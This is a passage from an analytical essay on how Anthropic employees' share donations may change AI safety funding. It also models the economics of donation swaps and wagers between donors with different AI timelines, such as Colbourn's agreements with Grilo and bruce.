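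Coefficient Giving's funding is not entirely separate from Anthropic, because its main funders, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, invested early in the company. KSL reports that, according to a spokesperson, they moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. If that nonprofit supports the same causes, a fall in Anthropic's share price would reduce both the donations expected from Anthropic shareholders and some of the existing funding.

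In 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, committed $1 billion to building up its grantmaking. That is large compared with current AI safety funding, but the foundation will not necessarily spend it on AI safety. OpenAI's shareholders are also on a later timeline than Anthropic's. In late 2025, Reuters reported that OpenAI might file for an IPO as early as the second half of 2026, but by October it was planning one for 2027. OpenAI has also proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would pay returns from AI companies directly to people rather than make grants to charities.

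### Where the money will probably go

TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggest that the employees' money will mostly go to organisations associated with effective altruism and to AI safety research. Many charities in the first group have nothing to do with AI. Donors who rely on GiveWell will fund malaria medicine and bed nets. The head of Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals, expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said in May that she expected the company's success to bring more philanthropic support for disease research and for sharing the prosperity from AI.

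This also matters to Bob, because if donors from AI companies give large sums to global health, Alice's repayment in 2031 may do less good there than the same amount would today. The effect should be smaller for charities that can use a lot of money, such as GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households. GiveDirectly has spent months preparing to grow, partly by arranging a supply of cheap phones on which people can receive the money.

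Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, expects that within AI safety, technical research, tests of AI models and moderate governance work will benefit most. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, has argued for work that helps "companies do more and more risk-reducing things that don't slow them down". Groups that want to stop or sharply restrict AI development, such as PauseAI and MIRI, will probably receive much less. This could happen even if donors aren't acting out of self-interest, because people who work at Anthropic presumably think it is right to build advanced AI there and so will tend to find the case against it unconvincing.

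Some groups turn down industry money. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, takes nothing from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It told Transformer that in practice it had been even stricter, declining donations to protect its impartiality. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, does not accept personal donations from employees of companies that build the most advanced AI. But Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. Several other nonprofits, including the Center for AI Safety, have published no policy on gifts from those companies' employees.

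The problem is most serious for nonprofits that might check Anthropic's safety claims. Anthropic's safety policy requires these reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky has acknowledged that its employees could become a major source of donations for these nonprofits. A reviewer that depends on gifts of Anthropic stock would have a reason to want the share price to stay high, even if it held no shares.

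It is harder to say how much money political work will get. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that advocates AI safeguards. The LessWrong essay on selling shares estimated that advocates were spending about a quarter of that per year to influence US policy, so this kind of advocacy is no longer as short of money as it was. But Anthropic has ruled out using the Public Benefit Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, and its match is for gifts to charity. An early employee who gives up $1 million of stock can therefore send $4 million to a research charity, but at most $1 million to a political group. By March 2026, employees had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four candidates who support AI safety measures.

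METR and PauseAI may therefore still need money from donors with no ties to the industry when other groups have plenty. Coefficient Giving could cover some of the shortfall if Anthropic's employees take over its other grants, but the director of PauseAI US has accused Coefficient Giving of serving Anthropic's interests and refusing to fund her group for that reason.

### How quickly AI safety funding could grow

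The employees' shares and the match are the best guide to new AI safety money in the next few years, because the co-founders have to wait longer and the Public Benefit Fund may have other priorities. The employees' shares and the match are together worth about $70 billion at $87.64 a share. The table below adds a fraction of that $70 billion to the $1.8 billion that the main funders expected to give in 2026, and assumes those funders keep giving at that rate. The fractions, and the periods over which the money is given, are invented.

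| Part going to AI safety | Spent over | New money a year | Total a year | Growth on 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | $0.7 billion | $2.5 billion | 1.4 times |
| 30% | 5 years | $4.2 billion | $6.0 billion | 3.3 times |
| 50% | 3 years | $11.7 billion | $13.5 billion | 7.5 times |

Under the logarithmic function, waiting is better only if a donor's savings grow by more than the factor in the last column. In the first row, an employee who turned down the April tender offer and saw their shares rise 3.4 times would have been right to wait. In the second, waiting and donating in April would have been almost equally good. In the third, selling and donating in April would have been better.

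None of the rows reaches the tenfold rise that Kaufman imagined. The third row is also hard to believe, since funders already have too few staff and promising applications to spend the money they have. Even the second row would be a very large change for a field this size.

### Reasons to expect less, or later

Rich people often give less than they say they will. David Callahan, who founded the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that the very rich tend towards "modest giving or inaction" early on, partly because they are busy. Their values can also change. Callahan still expects Anthropic's co-founders to eventually keep their pledge to give away 80% of their equity. But they could wait until 2045 without breaking the pledge, and that may be too late for AI safety.

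Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, thinks few technology executives have managed to give away their fortunes. But he expects this generation to move faster, because it associates AI with both extreme danger and great promise.

Employees can also fulfil a pledge without money reaching a working charity, by giving their shares to a donor-advised fund, which has no annual payout requirement. Adam Nash, the chief executive of Daffy, which provides such funds to Anthropic's staff, says that people who work in AI are already giving. He has a commercial interest in the funds, but he sees more of his customers' behaviour than most people do.

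The amount also depends on Anthropic's share price. The expected value of the fund, pledges and match fell by $12 billion between the first day of trading and the following Monday. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit in the second. If its revenue stops growing quickly, it could find those commitments very hard to meet. Analysts' early valuations ranged from $92 a share to a two-year target of $155.

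Charities have lost promised money like this before. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been one of the main funders of effective altruism, was later convicted of fraud. Nonprofits that had counted on grants from FTX's Future Fund did not get them, and some that had already been paid had to return the money.

Unlike FTX, Anthropic has a real product and real revenue. Kaufman told Transformer that even if the AI industry collapsed, nobody would claw back donations of shares that employees had earned legitimately. A crash would therefore mainly hurt charities that had hired staff or signed leases expecting future donations.

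A donor who has given everything early could not help them. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is an 80% chance that AI safety funding grows fivefold and a 20% chance that a crash cuts it in half. Under the logarithmic function, a dollar saved for later does a fifth as much good as a dollar given now in the first case, and twice as much in the second. On average it does 0.56 times as much, compared with 0.2 times if there were no risk of a crash. Giving now is still better unless the chance of a crash is at least about 44%. But if funding would otherwise grow only 1.4 times, as in the first row of the table, waiting would be equally good at a 22% chance of a crash.

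This assumes that the donor's savings hold their value. If they are in AI shares that lose 80% in the crash, each dollar saved would do only 0.4 times as much good as a dollar given now, even though charities would need money most then.

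## Agreements that donors have made

Only two publicly known agreements clearly count as swaps over time that fund AI safety. Greg Colbourn, a PauseAI supporter, made one with Vasco Grilo and the other with a forum user called bruce, and he is the one who pays later in both. Grilo modelled his agreement on a 2017 wager between the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who has long warned that AI may kill everyone. Caplan made a similar wager with Colbourn in 2026.

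| Parties | Start | Paid first | Owed later, plus inflation | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky | January 2017 | $100 to Yudkowsky | $200 to Caplan | January 2030 |
| Grilo and Colbourn | June 2024 | €10,000 to PauseAI | €20,000 to Grilo or a charity he chooses | January 2028 |
| bruce and Colbourn | March 2025 | $5,000 to PauseAI US | $3,125, then $4,375, to bruce or a charity bruce chooses | July 2026, then January 2028 |
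| Caplan and Colbourn | April 2026 | $250 to Colbourn | $500 to Caplan | January 2030 |

### The wager that supplied the design

Anyone who bet on human extinction and won would be dead before they could collect, so Caplan and Yudkowsky agreed that Caplan, the optimist, would pay at the start. Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. If Yudkowsky is right about AI, he will have had the use of $100 in the meantime.

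Yudkowsky had made a similar bet in 2008, when someone called Unknown paid him $10, according to LessWrong's *Bets Registry*. He will owe Unknown $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody builds a superintelligent AI without trying to make it friendly and the world survives. Under the 2017 bet, by contrast, he owes Caplan $200 even if AI makes no further progress.

The 2017 terms cover several cases that Spierling's example of Alice and Bob leaves open. The world doesn't count as having ended as long as biological humans are still on its surface, however bad their lives are. Caplan's heirs can collect the money, and Yudkowsky's main heir must pay if they inherit more than $200 from him. If the US consumer price index becomes unreliable, the two will agree on another index or ask a third party. If everything looks normal in 2030, Yudkowsky can't refuse to pay on the grounds that everyone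 might be living in a simulation or that an AI might be deceiving them.

Neither man treated the wager as a clear test of his beliefs. Caplan thought he was mainly betting that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, because savings at that rate would also double by 2030. Yudkowsky wrote in a comment that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning his. He jokingly wondered how to exploit this, and decided to bet on the end of the world against someone who always won. He stressed that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view about when the world would end. One reader pointed out that the stakes were trivial compared with what both men would earn by 2030. Another thought the largest uncertainty was whether they would remember the wager and bother to settle it.

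The wager was not a donation swap, since no charity was involved and Yudkowsky could spend the $100 on anything.

### Grilo and Colbourn

In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) explains that 78% of his past donations had gone to the Long-Term Future Fund, which mainly supports AI safety. He had since become sceptical about work to reduce existential risk and thought animal welfare was the best use of money. He guessed that the chance of human extinction was one in 10 million per year over the next decade. He decided to bet with someone very worried about AI so that he would have more to give to animals later. He first thought of Colbourn, who expected AGI within five years and put the chance of doom at about 90% if it arrived.

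Colbourn owes the money if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. The €20,000 rises with US consumer prices from April 2024, and he must pay it in January 2028. Grilo will decide a month earlier who receives it. He prefers a charity, because he would lose 10% to tax if the money came to him first. If he has died or can't decide, it goes to the last organisation he named. When he wrote the post, that was The Humane League, which campaigns for better treatment of farmed animals. Both men typed their full names under the terms as informal signatures.

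Grilo also tried to add a tax swap like Inger and Robert's. PauseAI has a Dutch legal entity, so a Dutch donor could have made the gift, paid less income tax and received the €10,000 from Grilo. He asked three organisations and posted in two online groups, but found no donor.

He compared the agreement with leaving the money in a global share fund. At a real return of 5% a year, €10,000 would grow to about €12,000 by January 2028. He expected donations to animal welfare to do nearly as much good then as in 2024, so he needed to receive at least 60% of the €20,000 on average. He expected to receive 90%, or €18,000, and put the gain at €8,000, or about $8,700. But this subtracts only the original €10,000. He could have had €12,000 to donate in 2028 without the agreement, so by his own reasoning the gain was nearer €6,000, or $6,600. He estimated that a dollar spent on campaigns for chickens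 improves 8.2 years of chicken life, so this correction lowers the benefit from 71,500 chicken-years to about 54,000.

Grilo also had reasons that were harder to quantify. He was more confident of being repaid because Colbourn's motive was altruistic. Paying PauseAI also felt much like making a large donation, which he was used to, and was easier to justify to his family.

Colbourn thought $10,000 would do much more good at PauseAI in 2024 than $19,000 would at the end of 2027. He also hoped his start-up shares and cryptocurrency would more than double in value if humanity survived, which would cover the repayment. Several commenters told him to borrow from a bank instead, but he has no stable income and banks had turned him down. He would have preferred five years to repay, but accepted a shorter term so that the first such agreement would be made. He approved of Grilo's interest in animals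 but would have agreed whatever Grilo planned to do with the money.

### Publicity as a motive

Colbourn bet mainly to show publicly how seriously he took the danger. If the attention persuaded even one more person to share his concern, he would count it as a win. Caplan and Yudkowsky had already made a small bet, so he thought his had to involve a significant sum. He had wanted to bet "with enemies, not friends", ideally with an effective accelerationist, meaning someone who wants AI development to go faster. Grilo belongs to the effective altruism movement, and Colbourn thought a bet with someone outside it would have sent a stronger signal.

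One commenter on Colbourn's bet thought it slightly bad to make a public bet that loses money on average, present it as a judgment about the facts, and hope that publicity for a cause makes up the loss. Another agreed that such bets become a worse guide to what people believe. Colbourn said he didn't expect to lose money, because he saw about a 50% chance of never having to pay and expected high returns on his investments.

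The critics have a point, because Colbourn could have had several reasons for accepting the same terms. Suppose he would otherwise give the €20,000 to PauseAI in 2028. Let *q* be the chance that he has to pay, and let *w* be how much good a euro does at PauseAI in 2028, if humanity survives, compared with a euro in 2024. Let *s* be the value he puts on the publicity, as a fraction of the value of €10,000 to PauseAI in 2024. Ignoring investment returns, the agreement is worthwhile to him if

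2*qw* < 1 + *s*.

If money is equally useful in both years (*w* = 1) and publicity is worth nothing, he should agree only if *q* is below 50%, so agreeing would show that he thinks catastrophe by 2028 is more likely than not. The threshold rises to 75% if the publicity is worth half as much as the donation. If a euro in 2028 does only 40% as much good as one in 2024, he should agree even if he is certain that humanity will survive. Someone who sees only the terms can't tell which of these cases applies.

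The agreement is even weaker evidence that Grilo believes his own estimate of extinction risk, which is one in 10 million per year. That estimate may be right, but he needed to receive only 60% of the money on average, so if he trusted Colbourn completely, he could have agreed while putting the chance of extinction by 2028 at almost 40%.

### bruce's conditional gift

The second swap has two instalments and a different survival condition. In *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers*, bruce (2025) reports giving $5,000 to PauseAI US, which Colbourn had chosen. In return, Colbourn promised $7,500 in total, so the exchange ratio *k* is 1.5, compared with 2 in Grilo's agreement. bruce attributes the difference to Colbourn's reasons, which were unrelated to timelines. The terms still implied a higher chance of catastrophe than bruce's best guess. bruce posted the agreement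 partly to share a legal template, because doubts about whether a court would enforce such promises seemed to be deterring people.

Colbourn owes bruce each instalment only if more than 1 billion biological humans are alive when it falls due. If a catastrophe killed 90% of the world's roughly 8 billion people, about 800 million would be left, and Colbourn would owe bruce nothing. He would still owe Grilo €20,000 if he or an heir survived. None of the published conditions excuses a later payer because AI has made them poor.

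More than 1 billion people were alive in July 2026, so Colbourn owed bruce $3,125 plus inflation. This seems to be the first repayment due under any of the four agreements. bruce's post has no update about it, so it is unclear whether Colbourn paid. If he did, bruce has recovered 62.5% of the original gift in real terms and must wait until 2028 for the rest.

One reader, Nick Laing, offered to give $2,500 at the same ratio, and would have excused Colbourn from his side of the agreement if fewer than 5 billion people were alive. Laing saw this as more of a donation trade than a wager, and liked that his chosen charity could receive more than if he had invested the money. But according to bruce, Colbourn wanted agreements of $10,000 to $250,000, preferably lasting until about 2030. Colbourn also preferred donors from outside effective altruism, or ones who would not otherwise have given to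 PauseAI or the movement's other causes. It is unclear whether Colbourn accepted Laing's offer.

### Caplan and Colbourn

In April 2026, Caplan (2026) announced in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that Colbourn had accepted the terms Yudkowsky agreed to in 2017, but with stakes 2.5 times as large. This was still a thousandth of the $250,000 that Colbourn had offered to bet. Caplan wrote that nobody else had tried to make this bet with him, but Colbourn had said in 2024 that he had already tried to interest Caplan without success.

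Caplan thought the new wager was much better for him than the old one, because he expected to double his money in less than four years. He added that pessimists should think the opposite, since AI had advanced faster than most people expected in 2017. He also complained that he had never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years. But that is a poor test of someone like Colbourn, who wants money early to prevent the catastrophe. Like the 2017 wager, this one doesn't require anyone to donate.

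### Offers and attempts

Before Grilo came forward, Colbourn had spent nearly a year offering on the social network X to repay double in five years. He said only one person had accepted, for about $30. After Grilo's post, at least six commenters said they would bet against Colbourn or consider it, and one was willing to risk a six-figure sum. Another wrote that several people would take the animal welfare side for almost any amount above $1,000. Colbourn was discussing similar sums with a couple of people but found it hard to guarantee that he would pay.

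None of these commenters offered to join Colbourn's side of the bet. Donors like Alice may therefore find partners more easily than donors like Bob do, at least if they offer to repay double. The offers don't show how many early payers would accept a *k* of 1.2.

*How can I bet on short timelines* describes a similar, earlier trade. Its writer, who saw a 50% chance that the world would pass a point of no return by 2030, had taken money in exchange for a larger repayment later, but thought a cheap loan would have been better. Help was scarcer than money, so the post suggested asking capable people with longer timelines to act for five years as if the writer's forecast were correct, after which the writer would act as if theirs were. This would also be a swap over time, with work exchanged instead of money, and the person with short timelines would again receive first.

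A follow-up, *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines*, considers an exchange in the opposite direction. The writer would pay someone with longer timelines now. In return, if that person later came to share the writer's view, they would say so publicly and give the writer a platform. The writer was not very happy with these ideas either, and no one appears to have acted on them. Spierling asked in *Trade between altruists with different AI timelines* whether any initiative helped people make such trades. The agreements that existed at that time had come about through personal contact and forum posts.

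### Bets that pay only at the end

Several people who disagree about AI have made ordinary bets instead, in which nobody pays until the result is known. Grilo describes one in *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 kUSD*. He will lose $2,000 or win $1,000, depending on whether US unemployment stays below 8% in 2027. He is still open to bets of up to $10,000 against short timelines. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus staked $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026. A crash requires at least two of three events, one of which is Anthropic's annual revenue being below $400 million. Remmelt, who bet on a crash, now looks almost certain to lose.

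In August 2026, MacAskill and the economist Benjamin Moll made a bet that could send money to AI safety (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026). MacAskill wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real output per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Moll would then give $40,000 to an AI safety charity of his choice. Otherwise MacAskill pays Moll $10,000 in cash. Both sums rise with inflation, and the two men rely on each other's honour and reputation for payment. Two other people on MacAskill's side made similar bets for cash, with $50,000 at stake against $200,000.

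Moll's donation would arrive only after the economy had begun to grow explosively. Colbourn would probably consider that too late, but the timing fits MacAskill's preference for spending during an intelligence explosion.

### One later payer

The two donation swaps sent about $16,000 to AI safety groups, less than 0.001% of what the main funders expected to give in 2026. In return, Colbourn owes roughly $29,000 before inflation. The swaps show that donors can agree on terms and that an early payer will give thousands of dollars in exchange for a promise, but they are weak evidence about what other later payers would agree to. Colbourn owns property and risky investments, can't get a bank loan, and wants publicity. An AI company employee with a high salary and plenty of shares might offer less or have no reason to swap.

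Colbourn wanted people to know about his agreement, and bruce wanted others to copy the template. Two donors who only wanted to move money between years would have no reason to post about it, so private swaps may exist.

The two swaps also do not test the argument that donors should give before money from Anthropic's shareholders arrives. Both began before Kaufman made that argument in December 2025, and both support campaigns that this money will probably not reach. Colbourn agreed to them because he expected a catastrophe within a few years. A donor who expects funding to grow but thinks AI will take decades would have a different reason to agree to pay later, and no publicly known swap has yet involved such a donor.

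## How much later giving a present donation should buy

Colbourn has promised to repay between 1.5 and 2 times what each early payer gave, after inflation. Whether that is a good price depends on what each donor could do without the swap. Bob could invest his money and give a larger sum to global health later. Alice could keep the money she would owe him and give it to AI safety later, or borrow from a bank to give now. Bob's alternatives set the lowest exchange ratio *k* he should accept, and Alice's set the highest she should offer.

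### The lowest ratio the early payer can accept

Suppose Bob's investments earn a real return *r* for *T* years. Each dollar he keeps then becomes (1 + *r*)^*T* dollars for global health. Each dollar he gives to AI safety brings in *k* dollars for global health, but only if Alice pays and would not have given that money to global health anyway. Let *q* be the chance that both are true, assuming humanity survives. The swap is better for Bob than investing if

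*kq* > (1 + *r*)^*T*.

Grilo's threshold of 60% comes from this condition, since *k* is 2 and a return of 5% a year over 3.67 years multiplies money by 1.20. He based the 5% on global share returns between 1900 and 2022. If shares instead returned 10% a year until 2028, he would need a *q* of 71%, and above about 21% a year he would do better to invest even if Colbourn were certain to pay.

Such returns are unlikely, but they are most likely if AI makes companies far more productive without killing anyone, and in that case Colbourn would have to pay. A fixed ratio would then leave Grilo with less than he could have had. As a possible remedy, bruce mentions promising the equivalent of shares in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, instead of a sum of money. If Alice owes *m* times as many shares as Bob's gift would have bought, he needs only *mq* > 1 and doesn't have to guess *r*.

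Bob's estimate of extinction risk doesn't appear in the condition, because extinction would make his investments as useless as Alice's promise. It matters only if his best alternative is to give to his own cause today. Let *v* be the good a dollar does for that cause at the later date, relative to a dollar now, allowing for the chance that nobody is alive to spend it. Bob then also needs *kqv* > 1. If Grilo had been certain that a surviving Colbourn would pay, and thought money for animals would be just as useful in 2028 barring extinction, he could have gained from the agreement with any estimate of extinction risk below 50%. Reading his 60% threshold as a 40% limit on extinction risk makes the limit too strict, because it assumes his investments would still be useful after everyone had died.

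Bob also needs a larger later donation if his cause's best opportunities are disappearing. If he thinks a dollar for global health will do only 70% as much good in 2028 as today, he needs *kq* to be above 1.43, so a *k* of 2 requires a *q* of 71%. But Bob may see some value in AI safety, which reduces the later donation he needs. If he thinks a dollar for it now does as much good as 20 cents for global health in 2028, he needs a *kq* of 1.00 instead of 1.20, so a *k* of 2 requires a *q* of only 50%.

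### The highest ratio the later payer can offer

Alice gains a dollar for AI safety now and may owe *k* dollars later. Let *p* be her probability that the payment falls due. Colbourn's chance of having to pay, written *q* when publicity was the issue, is *p* from here on. Let *w* be how much good a dollar of her own would do at that date, compared with a dollar for AI safety now. She should agree if

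*kpw* < 1.

At a *p* of 50% and a *w* of 1, she can offer a ratio of at most 2. Colbourn used roughly these figures when he said he did not expect to lose money, so on those figures he only broke even. But his comments on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* imply a *w* well below 0.5, which would raise his maximum above 4.

A swap is possible if some ratio satisfies both donors:

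(1 + *r*)^*T*/*q* < *k* < 1/(*pw*).

The table uses Grilo's 5% return and 3.67 years. In the last two rows, Alice expects no catastrophe. Her *w* comes from the logarithmic function, with AI safety funding growing 1.4-fold or 3.3-fold by then.

| Alice's *p* | Alice's *w* | Bob's *q* | Lowest *k* for Bob | Highest *k* for Alice | Possible swap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 90% | 1.33 | 2.00 | Yes |
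| 50% | 1 | 60% | 1.99 | 2.00 | Barely |
| 90% | 1 | 90% | 1.33 | 1.11 | No |
| 90% | 0.5 | 90% | 1.33 | 2.22 | Yes |
| 90% | 0.5 | 50% | 2.39 | 2.22 | No |
| 100% | 0.71 | 90% | 1.33 | 1.40 | Barely |
| 100% | 0.30 | 90% | 1.33 | 3.30 | Yes |

As the third row shows, a donor who gives catastrophe a 10% chance and thinks money will be just as useful later has no reason to swap. Many people who worry about AI would put the chance of catastrophe in the next few years at about 10%. They would have a reason to swap only if they also thought early money was especially valuable, and a donor who thinks that doesn't need to expect a catastrophe. The last row describes someone who thinks AI will turn out well but expects Anthropic's shareholders to more than triple AI safety funding.

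Bob's trust matters as much as Alice's beliefs. Halving *q* doubles the lowest ratio he can accept, which cancels the benefit of halving either *p* or *w*.

The donors have to bargain over where in the range *k* falls. With the figures in the first row, a *k* of 2 gives Grilo the whole gain. A *k* of 1.63 would split the gain evenly in one sense, since 1.63 is about 23% above Grilo's minimum and Colbourn's maximum is about 23% above 1.63. Colbourn may have accepted 2 because of the publicity, or because his real maximum was much higher.

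### Where the later payer's money comes from

Alice's condition leaves out a cheaper option she may have, which is to give her own savings to AI safety today. If they earn the same return as Bob's, this costs her (1 + *r*)^*T* dollars of later giving for each dollar now, or 1.20 on Grilo's figures. Bob can never accept less than that, because *q* is at most 1. Alice should therefore donate whatever savings she is willing to give before she offers anyone a swap.

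Several people, including Yudkowsky in an earlier exchange, made a version of this argument to Colbourn. A commenter on Grilo's post restated it, saying that Colbourn would do better to give a sum to PauseAI directly than to lock up twice as much to get someone else to give it. To be sure of having €20,000 in 2028 at a 5% return, Colbourn would have had to set aside about €16,700 in 2024. PauseAI could have received that €16,700 instead of €10,000 from Grilo.

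The swap helps Alice only if she will repay from money that she can't or shouldn't give now. The clearest example is future salary. She could also repay from an asset that she can't sell yet, or one that she expects to grow by more than *k*. Colbourn expected his start-up shares and cryptocurrency to grow that much, so by his forecast, selling them in 2024 would have cost him more than repaying Grilo. One commenter observed that someone with this motive is really betting on high investment returns rather than on doom.

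Bob would feel safest if Alice put the repayment in a locked account, but if she has enough money to do that, she doesn't need the swap.

### The annual rate in each agreement

Agreements of different lengths are easier to compare by their real annual rate than by their ratio. For a single repayment, the rate is *k*^(1/*T*) − 1. Grilo's agreement doubles the money in 3.67 years, which is 20.8% a year.

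For bruce, who receives two instalments, the rate *i* is the one at which their combined value in March 2025 equals the original gift:

5,000 = 3,125/(1 + *i*)^1.33 + 4,375/(1 + *i*)^2.83.

The solution is about 20.7%. The exact figure depends slightly on the days on which the payments fall due.

| Agreement | *k* | Years until repayment | Real annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | 2 | 13 | 5.5% |
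| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | 2 | 3.67 | 20.8% |
| bruce and Colbourn, 2025 | 1.5 | 1.33 and 2.83 | 20.7% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | 2 | about 3.7 | about 20.5% |

Colbourn's three agreements have almost the same rate, although bruce's ratio looks much lower than the others. As bruce says, the total sum implies less favourable odds than Grilo's, but the earlier repayment accounts for most of the difference. If catastrophe were equally likely each year and *w* were 1, Colbourn would break even on either swap at an annual risk of about 17%.

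The shorter agreement requires more trust in one respect. At a 5% return, bruce needs to receive at least 74% of the promised money on average, while Grilo needs 60%. This difference matters for risks that are there from the start, such as the chance that a person never meant to pay, because a longer agreement at the same annual rate compensates the early payer more for them. It doesn't matter if Colbourn's chance of failing to pay grows steadily with time, because both early payers could tolerate a chance of about 13% a year.

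Annual rates also make the room for bargaining easier to see. A *q* of 90% over 3.67 years is a failure rate of about 2.8% a year, so Grilo needed a return of about 8.1% to match his investments. Colbourn could pay up to 20.8% if he put his chance of having to pay at 50% and valued later money as much as present money. His earlier offer on X, to repay double in five years, comes to about 15% a year, which is near the middle of that range.

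### Borrowing from a bank instead

The economist Scott Sumner asked under Caplan's 2017 post, "How is this different from any other loan?" If the world ends, he won't have to repay his mortgage either. This is a serious problem for the case for swaps. Alice's promise costs her little because she probably won't have to keep it, but the same is true of a promise to repay a bank, and the bank doesn't charge her more because of her fears.

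The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish recommend that people who share those fears borrow money. They estimate that real interest rates would be substantially higher if financial markets expected transformative AI soon. They think low rates are a reason to doubt short timelines, but anyone confident that markets are wrong can borrow cheaply and spend the money on AI safety.

Zach Stein-Perlman applied the argument to Colbourn's agreement. He wrote in the comments that Colbourn could have borrowed $10,000, given it to PauseAI and paid back about $15,000 after four years. He added that the market for such bets is in effect the market for four-year personal loans.

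US bank rates support his estimate. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer Credit* release gives an average rate on two-year personal loans of 12.27% in 2024, when Grilo and Colbourn made their agreement, and 11.90% in the third quarter of 2026. FRED's *Finance Rate on Personal Loans at Commercial Banks, 24 Month Loan* (2025), which carries the same series, gives 11.57% for May 2025, two months after bruce announced the second swap. These rates include inflation, while the rates in the agreements are added to inflation. With inflation at 3% a year, 12.27% is a real rate of about 9%, less than half of what Colbourn promised.

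Colbourn's rate is closer to a credit card's. Adding 3% inflation to 20.8% gives about 24%. The average rate on card accounts that incurred interest was 22.36% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the same release.

The comparison with personal loans is rough. The Federal Reserve's (2026) figure is a simple average of each bank's most common rate, so it reflects what an ordinary customer pays, not what a bank would charge someone with an irregular income. The loans are also shorter than Grilo's agreement, and borrowers usually repay them monthly. On a two-year loan of $10,000 at 12.27%, Alice would owe about $472 a month, and her payments in the first year would total more than half the original sum. A swap with one payment at the end moves her giving forward by much longer.

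Even so, if Alice can borrow from a bank, that limits what she should offer Bob. At a real interest rate of *b*, she should not agree to a *k* above (1 + *b*)^*T*, however unlikely she thinks repayment is. At 9% over 3.67 years, this limit is 1.37. If Bob puts *q* at 90%, his minimum is 1.33, so they can agree only on a ratio between 1.33 and 1.37. If Bob's *q* falls below about 87%, no ratio suits them both.

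In that narrow range, Alice and Bob divide the bank's margin, which is the difference between the 9% Alice would pay a bank and the 5% Bob earns on his investments. But the bank uses part of its margin to cover borrowers who don't pay, and part to check applicants and pursue debts. Bob would have to do that work himself, and with only one borrower he would have no other loans to make up for a loss. He comes out ahead only if Alice's chance of failing to pay is below about 3.7% a year.

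A highly paid AI company employee should therefore not pay anything close to Colbourn's rate without some further reason. Colbourn and others gave several.

**No access to credit.** Banks had already turned Colbourn down. Grilo agreed that a donor should take cheap loans first, but thought they should keep borrowing until another loan would cost as much as a swap, and then use both. On this view, Alice should go to the bank before she goes to Bob, but bank loans don't rule out a swap. An ordinary donor who has borrowed as much as a bank will lend is in the same position as Colbourn.

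**Margin calls.** People with investments can borrow against them. Stein-Perlman suggested that someone with $20,000 in shares could sell them, give away $10,000, and buy back $20,000 of shares with the remaining $10,000 and a $10,000 loan. Colbourn replied that a 50% fall would trigger a margin call, in which the lender demands more money or sells the investments. A fall that large would leave nothing after the debt, and lenders act sooner. A lender that requires the borrower's own stake to be at least a quarter of the shares' value would act after a fall of a third. Grilo can't demand anything before January 2028, so Colbourn can wait for a crash to pass.

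Colbourn could also borrow against cryptocurrency through Aave, an online lending platform, at about 10%. He worried that the rate might rise above 15% and that the platform might lose the cryptocurrency he put up as security. But even at 15% throughout, he would have owed about €16,700 on a €10,000 loan by January 2028, whereas he will owe Grilo about €22,300 if prices rise at 3% a year. The swap therefore cost him at least €5,600 more than this loan would have. In return, he avoided the risk of a forced sale and kept his cryptocurrency free for other uses.

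**A creditor who accepts donations.** The interest that Alice pays to a bank does no good by her lights, but a repayment to Bob's charity may do some. Let *g* be the value she puts on a dollar for Bob's cause, compared with a dollar that she could spend as she liked at the same date. Each dollar she pays Bob then costs her only 1 − *g*, and she should prefer the swap to the loan if

*k*(1 − *g*) < (1 + *b*)^*T*.

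In the discussion of Grilo's post, one commenter suggested that Colbourn's choice could make sense if he cared enough about animal welfare, and another asked how much would be enough. With a bank rate of 9% and a *k* of 2, a donor should choose Grilo over the bank if they think a dollar for farmed animals does at least about 31% as much good as the best use of their own later money. Concern for animals was not Colbourn's main reason, but it could matter more for other donors. Many people who give to AI safety think highly of global health or animal charities, and they could offer a higher *k* than the bank's rate alone would justify. The ideal partners disagree about which cause is best but respect each other's choice. Two donors who think each other's causes are worthless can only divide the bank's margin, unless Alice can't get a loan.

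A bank loan would not have brought Colbourn the publicity he wanted. But that publicity was worth more for the first such agreement than it will be for the tenth, so it is a poor basis for pricing later ones.

### Donors who differ in patience

Economists have studied a related problem, in which funders support the same cause but discount the future at different rates. A discount rate measures how quickly a person's concern for a benefit shrinks the further away it is in time. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2024) models two funders, one patient and one impatient. Each has a fixed budget, and both funders' unspent money earns interest at the same rate *r*.

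A funder who acts alone should spend a constant fraction of the remaining budget each year. With a discount rate δ, that fraction is

α = (*r*γ − *r* + δ)/γ,

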